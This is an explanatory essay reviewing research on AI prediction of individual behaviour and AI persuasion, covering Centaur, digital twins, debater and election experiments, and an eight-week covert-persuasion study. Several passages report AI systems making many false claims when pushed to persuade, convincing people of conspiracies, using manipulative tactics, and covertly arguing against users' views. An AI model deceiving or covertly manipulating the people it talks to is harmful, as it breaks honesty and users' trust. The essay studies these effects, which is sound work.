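Liu and Ding (2025) raise a relevant criticism in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed information from them. They deleted the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an order to press J every time in another, and deleted everything except the person's sequence of choices in a third. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four when it had only the choices. It did better with the full text than in any of these conditions, so it was using some of the context, but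 a good part of its success seems to come from patterns such as whether someone tends to repeat their last choice.

The design of the original comparison may have helped Centaur. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur could adapt to each person's habits during the session.

A system can predict people from their habits without grasping concepts. An insurer that sees a customer has renewed ten times can use a spreadsheet to predict an eleventh renewal, with no concept of loyalty. Habits help less when the situation is new. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested the AI model Centaur on a card-sorting task from outside its training data, and a simple specialised model predicted people's behaviour better. Centaur also had trouble behaving like a person when it had to make a series of choices itself, even in tasks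 it had trained on. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like behaviour from Centaur in one of those tasks, so the two groups disagree.

A better test of step 2 is whether a person's behaviour in one situation helps a model predict what the same person will do in another. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model built for this. After the model processed how people played one gambling game, its representations partly sorted those people by how much risk they took in a different game. The model also predicted choices better than Centaur did, though by a smaller margin in types of task that were missing from its training.

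Psych-101 contained almost no information about its participants, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge. Its successor, Psych-201, has 208,021 participants and includes their ages, nationalities and questionnaire answers. The paper that introduced it, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), states its main finding in its title. The chatbots people talk to have all had this further training, so they may be worse at imitating human choices than the same models were before it.

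### Simulated people and digital twins

Centaur's only information about a person is their moves in a game. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) started from life stories. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their childhoods, families, work and politics. The participants also answered a long social survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. The researchers then gave a model what they had on each person, except the answers they wanted to predict, and told it to imitate that person.

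People don't always answer consistently. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The first version of the study reported that its simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants reproduced their own, a figure that *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites. But always guessing the most popular answer, whoever the participant is, scores about 75% on the same measure.

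Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a model that Anthropic released in September 2026. These are the results for the survey:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always the most popular answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees given demographics and other survey answers | 72.6% |
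| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The model clearly used information about each person. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, so it could simply retrieve those. It also made inferences, such as that a full-time student probably had no workplace supervisor. Randomly removing 80% of the transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that half an hour of chat with an assistant could reveal most of what two hours would.

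Decision trees, a standard statistical method that involves no language model, did just as well. But they had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same question they were predicting. They can't be used for a question nobody has answered yet, such as how a person will respond to a new message. The model's result is therefore more impressive than a tie suggests, though it doesn't require special insight into people.

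The simulations did much worse at predicting choices in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Knowing someone's life story didn't help, partly because the simulations stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money. The insurance customer's reaction will probably be hard to predict too, because the letter asks her to do something that may cost her money, which is more like the games than a survey about religion.

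Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got still weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a model that has enough information about a real person to stand in for them. The researchers gave each twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences, then compared the twin's answers with that person's in 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

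The twins scored 74.8% for accuracy, which here measures how close an answer came to the person's own on the scale. Random answers scored 62.9%. A twin that knew only demographics scored 74.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The other 500 or so answers added almost nothing to age, income, politics and other demographics, which is close to the result that would make step 2 look weak.

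The twins did a little better at ranking people. Peng and colleagues found that the correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts averaged 0.20 across outcomes, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. They compare the 0.20 figure to the correlation between height and intelligence. Ranking can improve while accuracy stays the same. If two people would answer 2 and 4, predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order. A company that wants to phone the 10% of its customers most likely to give in needs only the ranking.

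Some of the failures are in areas where influence would matter most. The twins did worse on political questions and on questions where people want to look good. They also had trouble with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, which automatic renewals depend on. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, which was presumably described in their training data, but none in a new one. Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar gap between defining a concept and applying it.

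It's not clear how much of this newer models have fixed. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, and the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Opus 5.5 looks better on one of their main criticisms, that a twin resembles the generic model more than it resembles the person. When it was given interviews and surveys, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and its own generic version's 64% of the time. But that was on the survey, where the questions are familiar and people's views are fairly stable. Peng's 19 studies would be a fairer test.

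### Why averages are easier

Suppose each of 1,000 customers has a 60% chance of renewing. The best guess for any one customer is that they will renew, and that guess will be wrong 40% of the time. The total number of renewals is much more predictable. If the customers decide independently, it will fall between about 570 and 630 roughly 95% of the time. In a large group, the circumstances that lead some customers to cancel are mostly offset by those that lead others to renew.

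Models are quite good at predicting how groups of people answer questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a system small enough to run on a laptop. It predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions it hadn't seen, about 4.5% of a group would have had to change their answers to match its prediction. That share was 5.6% for a prediction that every group answers like the country as a whole, so much of the system's accuracy came from knowing the national figure.

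Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If a model predicts that everyone will act a bit more sensibly than they do, its average will be wrong too. In Peng's studies, the twins' averages were about as reliable as asking ten real people. When Park and colleagues had simulations take part in five published experiments, a very small sample, the best-informed ones ranked the effects by size almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made them about five times too large. That error matters less to someone choosing between messages, who needs to know which has the larger effect more than how large it is.

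### How prediction could turn into influence

The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A system has 10 messages that ask the customer to renew. Each would change the chance that she does so by a different amount, and these true effects vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The system predicts the effect of each message on her and sends the one with the highest prediction. Compared with a message picked at random, its expected gain is:

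r × 2 × 1.54

Here r is the correlation between the predicted and the true effects. The 1.54 is how many standard deviations the highest of 10 independent draws from a normal distribution is above the mean, on average. The system therefore picks a message whose predicted effect is that far above average, but the true effect is only r times as far above average. The gain is about 0.6 points at r = 0.2, about 2.5 at r = 0.8, and 3.1 with perfect prediction.

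The formula assumes that the effects and predictions are normally distributed and that the messages are independent. Ten rewordings of one letter would differ less in their effects than ten independent messages, so there would be less to gain by choosing among them. If a few messages had enormous effects, a good predictor could gain more than the formula implies.

The r in the formula is a correlation across messages for one person, so the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found shouldn't be used for it. Their figure is a correlation across people for one question, and it measures how well a twin predicts who will agree more.

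That difference also means a system can have a high r with little information about her. Suppose half of the variance in the effects comes from some messages being better for everyone, and half from her own tastes. A system that predicts the average effect of each message perfectly, but has no information about her, has an r of √0.5, or about 0.71. It gains 2.2 of the possible 3.1 points, and complete information about her would add only 0.9. If people differed more in which messages work on them, information about her would add more.

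Writing more messages does little to make up for poor prediction. A system with r = 0.2 gains 0.6 points from 10 messages and 1.0 from 100. It would need more than a billion messages to match what a system with r = 0.8 gains from 10.

A gain of 0.6 percentage points is useful to an insurer with a million customers because it means about 6,000 more renewals, but it barely changes how likely the woman with the letter is to renew. Even a system that could predict her perfectly would make her only about 3 points more likely to renew than a randomly chosen message would, and she could still throw the letter away.

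## Is understanding people what makes AI persuasive?

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can try one argument, read the reply and try another. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much this helps. Some people read a 200-word message that a model had written to change their minds about a political issue, while others discussed the issue with the same model. Depending on the model, the message moved opinions by 6 or 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a conversation moved them 3 or 4 points more.

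The extra points could come from the model learning about the person from her replies and tailoring its case to her, as in step 3 of the argument. But a conversation also lets the model present more facts, and if that explains the extra points, the influence has little to do with understanding her.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The hardest test of AI's persuasive power so far compared it with people who persuade competitively or professionally. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT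 about a non-political topic.

The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on facts. To find strong human competitors, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place.

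| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even individually, none of the 275 ordinary people, tournament winners and debaters was found to be as persuasive as the AI. The best was a coached debater with an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI's. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

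People give up nothing when they move a slider, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Their persuader was either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

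The contest took place in text between strangers, which probably suits a model better than a canvasser. The humans also couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. A friend, or a doctor writing to her own patient, might do much better than these strangers.

Most of the effect then wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to one too small to distinguish from zero. Those who had been asked for money received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time.

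### The election experiments

People often hold opinions on policy loosely, but their vote for president is usually firmer. In experiments that Nature published in December 2025, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before three national elections. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the work, reports that 2,306 US citizens took part before the 2024 race between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Each talked to a chatbot that supported one of the two candidates, and knew in advance that it would try to persuade them.

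*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that accompanied the research, reports that the bots moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100. A news agency report in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard put the shift at almost 4 points for Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris bot. In Canada and Poland, bots moved supporters of the opposing side by up to 10 points. About one person in 25 changed their voting intention in the United States, and about one in 10 did in Canada and Poland. Rand pointed out that people may not vote as they intend.

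Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which on a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because a point on a scale of support is not the same as a percentage point of the vote, but the bots seem to have been more effective than advertisements.

Americans may have been harder to persuade because they already knew so much about the candidates. Trump was in his third presidential campaign, and voters who had followed him for nine years had heard most of what a chatbot could tell them. The same researchers also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which few voters had firm views, and the effects reached double digits. The debater experiments also fit this explanation, since the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue. If the chatbots had worked mainly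 by reading people's characters, it is less obvious why voters would be harder to persuade about a famous candidate.

About a third of the effect remained in the United States after a month. Rand told the news agency that about half remained in Britain, where the Science experiments took place, but the paper reports 36% to 42%.

### Which changes make a model more persuasive

The *Science* experiments are the best source on what makes AI persuasive because they varied many factors at once. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared small models with large ones, trained some specifically to persuade, gave them different instructions, and gave some of them information about the person they were talking to.

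| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking replies with a model that predicts opinion change: open models | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

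For comparison, the average effect across everything they tried was 9.4 points.

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size and to differ only in the later training OpenAI gave them. That training therefore made more difference to persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in scale, and slightly more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase.

The researchers picked replies in much the same way as the insurer chooses among ten messages, but with real people. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this raised the effect of Llama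 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. That matched the older GPT-4o, which is far larger. Training models instead to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no reliable difference.

The commercial models gained less from the method, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike, like ten rewordings of the insurer's letter.

The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others each named a strategy. Providing facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction. The two strategies that depend most on understanding the other person did worse than the basic instruction. These were moral reframing, which presents a case in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the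 other person's experiences and listens without judging.

The models may have been bad at these strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues allow for this by limiting their conclusion to the strategies as current AI carries them out. But in the later experiments, human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts, even though people presumably understand each other well enough to use these methods.

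### Information density

The successful changes all made models put more facts into a conversation. The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions, and for 75% among commercial models.

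That is still a correlation. An instruction to use facts might also make a model sound calmer or better organised, and the tone could explain some of the effect. In a better test, part of the later experiments, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. It then tied with the coached debaters; the estimated difference was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.6.

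People also rated the slowed-down AI as more human, less enjoyable and less understanding. The largest changes were in how strong they thought its arguments were and how much they felt they had learned. Both ratings fell by about 12 points out of 100, compared with about 7 for feeling understood.

In the first two of these experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the human and AI groups. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no reliable difference in persuasive effect between AI and people. They don't know why the number matters so much. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. A longer list might also be more likely to include a claim that the particular person cares about.

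Facts seem to be less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, measured both what 14,779 British adults thought and what they did, such as whether they would sign a real petition with their own name and email address. Hackenburg and colleagues say this earlier work found that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action, and that a model's effect on what people think can be unrelated to its effect on what they do.

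That is why the researchers gave Claude a narrower instruction in the donation experiment, to explain concretely what a gift would achieve. The instruction worked very well. Knowing that such facts move donors takes insight into people, but the researchers supplied that insight, so the experiment can't show whether Claude would have thought of it.

### Does it help to know the person?

The Science experiments tested three ways of personalising a model's arguments. In the simplest, the researchers told the model how strongly the person agreed with the proposal and what reasons they had written down. The other two built such details, along with nine facts like age and political party, into the model's training or into the system that picked its replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no version added more than one point.

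*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, on controversial issues in the United States, messages written for the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. That result is compatible with a gain of half a point, which only a huge experiment could detect. But the paper also found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message. This conflicts with the *Science* experiments, which put the advantage of conversation at 3 points or more.

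The strongest evidence that personal knowledge helps comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 participants each argued an assigned side in a ten-minute debate against either GPT-4 or another person, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

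When GPT-4 had those facts, participants who debated it had 81% higher odds of moving closer to their opponent's view than participants who debated a human without them. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was 22%, which could easily have been chance. Humans who received the same facts were no more persuasive than humans who didn't.

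Six facts helped a lot here, while an opinion, written reasons and nine facts helped little in the Science experiments. The length of the messages probably explains part of the difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of the three stages of the debate. A message that short has room for few arguments, so information that helps the model select a good one is valuable. A model that can make 25 claims can mention the cost to parents, the effect on bullying and the evidence on exam results, and one of them may appeal to a mother of three whether or not the prompt mentions her children.

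The experiment that produced the 81% estimate was also small. The Science experiments had more than 80 times as many participants. The estimate has a wide margin of error, from 26% to 161%, and the effect of personal information alone, measured by comparing GPT-4 with and without it, only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. When a small experiment finds a significant effect, the estimate tends to be too high, because a lower one would not have been significant.

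The debates could also exaggerate the benefit of personal information because, unlike in the other conversations, participants had to argue for a position. People who do this often end up believing the position more, and this happened in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal information. So the information may have helped GPT-4 stop people from persuading themselves, which is useful in a debate but matters less when someone asks an assistant for advice.

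These results don't show what a model could do with much more information, such as the record an assistant builds up over two years of daily use, because a few facts and a paragraph of reasons are very little by comparison. As with the insurer's messages, the extra information would help most if people differed a lot in what persuades them, but Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that these differences are small.

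The comparison also understates the effect of what a chatbot learns about a person during the conversation. If she writes that her mother waited eleven months for an operation, even a chatbot without a profile can talk about waiting lists. The 0.43 points measure only the added effect of giving the model information beforehand. None of these experiments tested a chatbot that had to ignore the person's replies.

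### Persuasive models make more false claims

A model that makes more claims also gets a larger share of them wrong. In the Science experiments, 81% of claims were rated accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and personalisation would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among those who had started out opposed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

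The false claims seem to be a by-product of having to produce many facts. A model that has to give 25 facts about bus fares presumably runs out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

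False claims are no less compelling than true ones. In the debater experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

This makes persuasion harder to distinguish from manipulation, because someone who reads 37 claims in 14 minutes can't inspect many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. But opinions formed that way usually fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did. Participants could also have looked things up afterwards. Most of what the models did was still persuasion in form, but it used many false premises.

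### Deliberate manipulation

Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 people on models that try to manipulate. It found that how often a model tries manipulative tactics is a poor guide to how well they work. This is a problem for safety testing, because the easy test is to read transcripts and count the threats, guilt trips and false deadlines. That count might be high for a model that has little effect, or low for one that does a lot of harm. The finding also counts against a simple version of step 3, in which a model that knows manipulative tactics will succeed by using them.

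Conspiracy theories are a harder case for the view that AI persuades through facts, because few good facts support them. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) found two remedies. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to spread the belief. When people had already come to believe a theory, a later conversation in which the AI corrected it reversed the effect.

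The accuracy instruction can work even though lies were found to be no more persuasive than truth, because some claims have few true arguments behind them. A model can argue for either side of a policy on bus fares without lying, but it can say almost nothing true to support the claim that the moon landings were staged. An accuracy instruction should therefore protect people best against claims with no honest case behind them, and much less against one-sided advocacy.

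The instruction is also limited by the model's knowledge. The election chatbots were told to stick to facts but still made errors, and they made more when they supported right-wing candidates. Rand thinks this is because the models learned from the internet, where right-leaning material tends to be less accurate. Also, someone using a model to spread a conspiracy theory won't add the instruction, so the developer would have to.

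### Labels

Many proposals for dealing with AI persuasion start with labeling messages as AI-written. In a test reported in PNAS Nexus, such labels did not make messages less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this finding when they say there is only weak evidence that people will protect themselves by dismissing arguments from AI. The election experiments support their view, since participants changed their minds despite knowing they were talking to an AI with an agenda.

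In the GPT-4 debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI agreed with it more than people who thought it was human. Salvi and colleagues can't tell whether the belief led to the agreement or the reverse. People may find it easier to concede to a machine because nobody is there to enjoy winning, or they may have guessed that such well-written arguments came from a machine.

A warning that an AI is biased against the reader's party may reduce its persuasiveness more than a label saying that an AI wrote the text, because the warning gives the reader a particular reason for doubt. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who held a mistaken belief about economics had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view that most economists hold. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically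 biased. But such a warning can also make true claims less persuasive. ChatGPT had instructions not to make up evidence in that experiment, so people who trusted it less were more likely to keep a false belief.

### How much is due to understanding?

The answer depends on what the model is supposed to understand, but it certainly needs a grasp of concepts. It has to know which facts are relevant to bus fares and which side they favour, because thirty-seven true statements chosen at random would persuade nobody. This is the ability in step 1, and it may be part of why larger models are more persuasive.

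Understanding a particular person adds far less to an AI's persuasiveness, at least in long conversations. The best estimate is that giving a model information about the person in advance makes it about 5% more persuasive (0.43 points on top of 8.5).

The ability to predict what works on people in general lies between these, and here step 3 has some support. The system that picked the most promising reply made open models about a third more persuasive. It also led them to make about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, but at 0.3 points each, those would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. This calculation is rough, because the 0.3 comes from comparing instructions and may not carry over, but it suggests that the system was mostly finding better replies, not just longer lists of facts. The same method gained only 0.6 points with the commercial models, which are the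 ones most people use.

The coached debaters tied with the slowed-down AI while making fewer claims. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five per conversation. The slowed-down AI made about 12. So the debaters apparently got more out of each claim, whether because they chose better ones, explained them better or judged their audience better. If they judged their audience better, then humans still understand people better than AI does, and the AI wins at full speed because it can write 294 words in the time a debater takes to think of a first sentence.

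Models can therefore have the influence described in step 3 of the five-step argument without much of the individual prediction described in step 2. That makes influence easier to get than the argument assumes. An operator doesn't need a file on every voter, and a small open model with some extra training can be as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. But this influence is also cruder. It moves average opinion on an issue by several points, most of which disappear within a year, which is much less than getting a particular person to take a particular action.

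It also depends on people reading a lot of text. If the insurer replaces its letter with a chatbot, the chatbot needn't work out whether the customer cares most about price, cover or avoiding paperwork, because it can address all three in its first message. If she will read only two sentences, it has to pick one. The GPT-4 debates suggest that knowing about her would help more in that case, though they are a single experiment with a wide margin of error.

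## Do the effects measured in experiments appear in ordinary life?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to read what the chatbot wrote. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the election researchers recruited participants on gig-work websites. In ordinary life, people can close the chat or never bring up politics.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

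The best test of AI persuasion in everyday use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, November 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second and third groups used an ordinary chatbot, and the third group then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

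Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's views are spread. If views follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 moves someone from the 50th percentile to the 64th, and a shift of 0.034 moves them to the 51st. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the larger shift was equivalent to 21 percentage points and the smaller one to 1 point.

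The true covert effect may be zero. With about 1,050 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.085, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier views. Even the top of the resulting range, 0.12, is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Kalla's explanation is that a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. People open a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet or plan a meal, and economic policy rarely comes up. The covert result is about what we would expect if one user in eleven had a full persuasive conversation and the rest had none.

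The covert arguments may also have been weaker, because models persuade mostly by supplying many facts, and a remark slipped into an answer about something else has room for only a few. Some of the covert arguments also came weeks before the study ended, so their effect may have faded. But fading can't explain the whole gap. If the effect of the open conversation in Kalla's experiment faded as fast as in the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, it would still be about 0.14 after a month, four times the covert effect.

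The covert chatbot's secrecy should have made it more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure on 60 British policy issues, chosen mostly because AI had been especially persuasive on them. Before the chat, some people saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and its exact instructions. Disclosing the aim made the chatbot less persuasive. The chatbot in Kalla's experiment was open about its aim but still had about ten times the covert chatbot's effect, which suggests that attention matters much more than concealment.

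The experiment covered one policy, one chatbot and eight weeks. A biased chatbot would have many more chances to influence people on a subject they raise every day, such as money or health. Someone who has relied on an assistant for two years may also trust it more than someone who has had it for two months. If the covert effect kept growing at the same rate and none of it faded, it would reach 0.22 standard deviations in a year, but the effects of persuasion usually fade.

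Experiments like this are rare, partly because they are hard to run ethically. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines the tactics of AI agents in an earlier, discontinued experiment in which researchers at the University of Zurich covertly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum. Kalla's result is therefore the main evidence on covert persuasion in everyday use, and nobody has yet had time to repeat it.

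### Attention, settled views and trust

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that laboratory results overstate the danger of AI persuasion. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

Estimates of the cost of persuasion support Simon's argument. He cites one by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign would pay between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuaded with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. These figures include the cost of reaching voters, which presumably accounts for most of the $48 to $75, since a model can write an argument for almost nothing. Saving a quarter to a half is substantial for a campaign, but it is far less than the fall in the cost of writing.

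*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar case and calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". The AI in them has advantages that a canvasser at the door lacks. Participants have agreed to give their attention to a long conversation full of information. Tadepalli suspects people who sign up don't hold their views very strongly, and says they treat the AI as a trusted source by default.

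He is right about attention, as Kalla's experiment confirmed shortly afterwards. The point about weak views is only partly right. Chatbots changed American voters' views on Trump and Harris, though less than their views on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. People may also sign up for experiments because they want the money, however strong their opinions are. Trust seems the least important of the three, because participants in the election experiments knew that the chatbot had an agenda and many changed their minds anyway.

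Tadepalli deliberately limits his argument to AI that communicates information and opinions directly. He leaves out, for example, an AI that runs a social media platform and manipulates what it recommends. That system would not need to get anyone's attention, because the platform already has it.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns could try to use these effects in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* puts the figure for 2024 at about $50,000. The Democrats won by a landslide, although more than 90% of the 2026 spending on these advertisements supported Republicans.

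One AI-generated ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hiding inside a Trojan horse with a banner that read "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". He won. A Democratic strategist quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thinks such ads failed partly because they were absurd. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake", but couldn't recall what any of the ads were about.

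Whether or not these advertisements changed anyone's vote, they are a poor test of the laboratory findings. In the experiments, a chatbot held a conversation and supplied dozens of relevant facts, whereas the advertisements used AI to make pictures for an ordinary attack on an opponent.

Text-message campaigns are a better test. Some candidates used models to hold conversations with voters, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures for two of these campaigns. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with his chatbot. Marty Santalucia of Vector said that 10% to 20% of people who replied stayed for at least an hour. (Tadepalli attributes this figure to Parsi's campaign,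 but it is Vector's.) At these rates, a campaign that sends 1,000 texts can expect 12 to 17 conversations, of which one to three might last at least an hour.

Those few conversations can be intimate. Santalucia described a woman who, after 30 to 45 minutes, told the chatbot how she had come to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone before. She knew she was talking to a "digital assistant". Campaigns can read the transcripts, and one supplier, Convos.ai, scores each voter from 0 to 100 on how much they support the candidate.

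Vector had trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, the listening-based method that did worse in the *Science* experiments than a simple instruction to persuade. The method may be better at keeping people talking than at changing their minds.

Foreign governments had even more trouble finding an audience. CNA reports that the analysis firm Graphika found three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on influence operations, from 2024, which described five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and several used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

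### How much reach would matter?

Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves the people who talk to it by 10 points on a 100-point scale, which is about the average in the *Science* experiments. It reaches 2% of voters, slightly more than the texting campaigns managed, and a third of the effect lasts until election day. The average opinion among all voters then moves by:

10 × 0.02 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07 points

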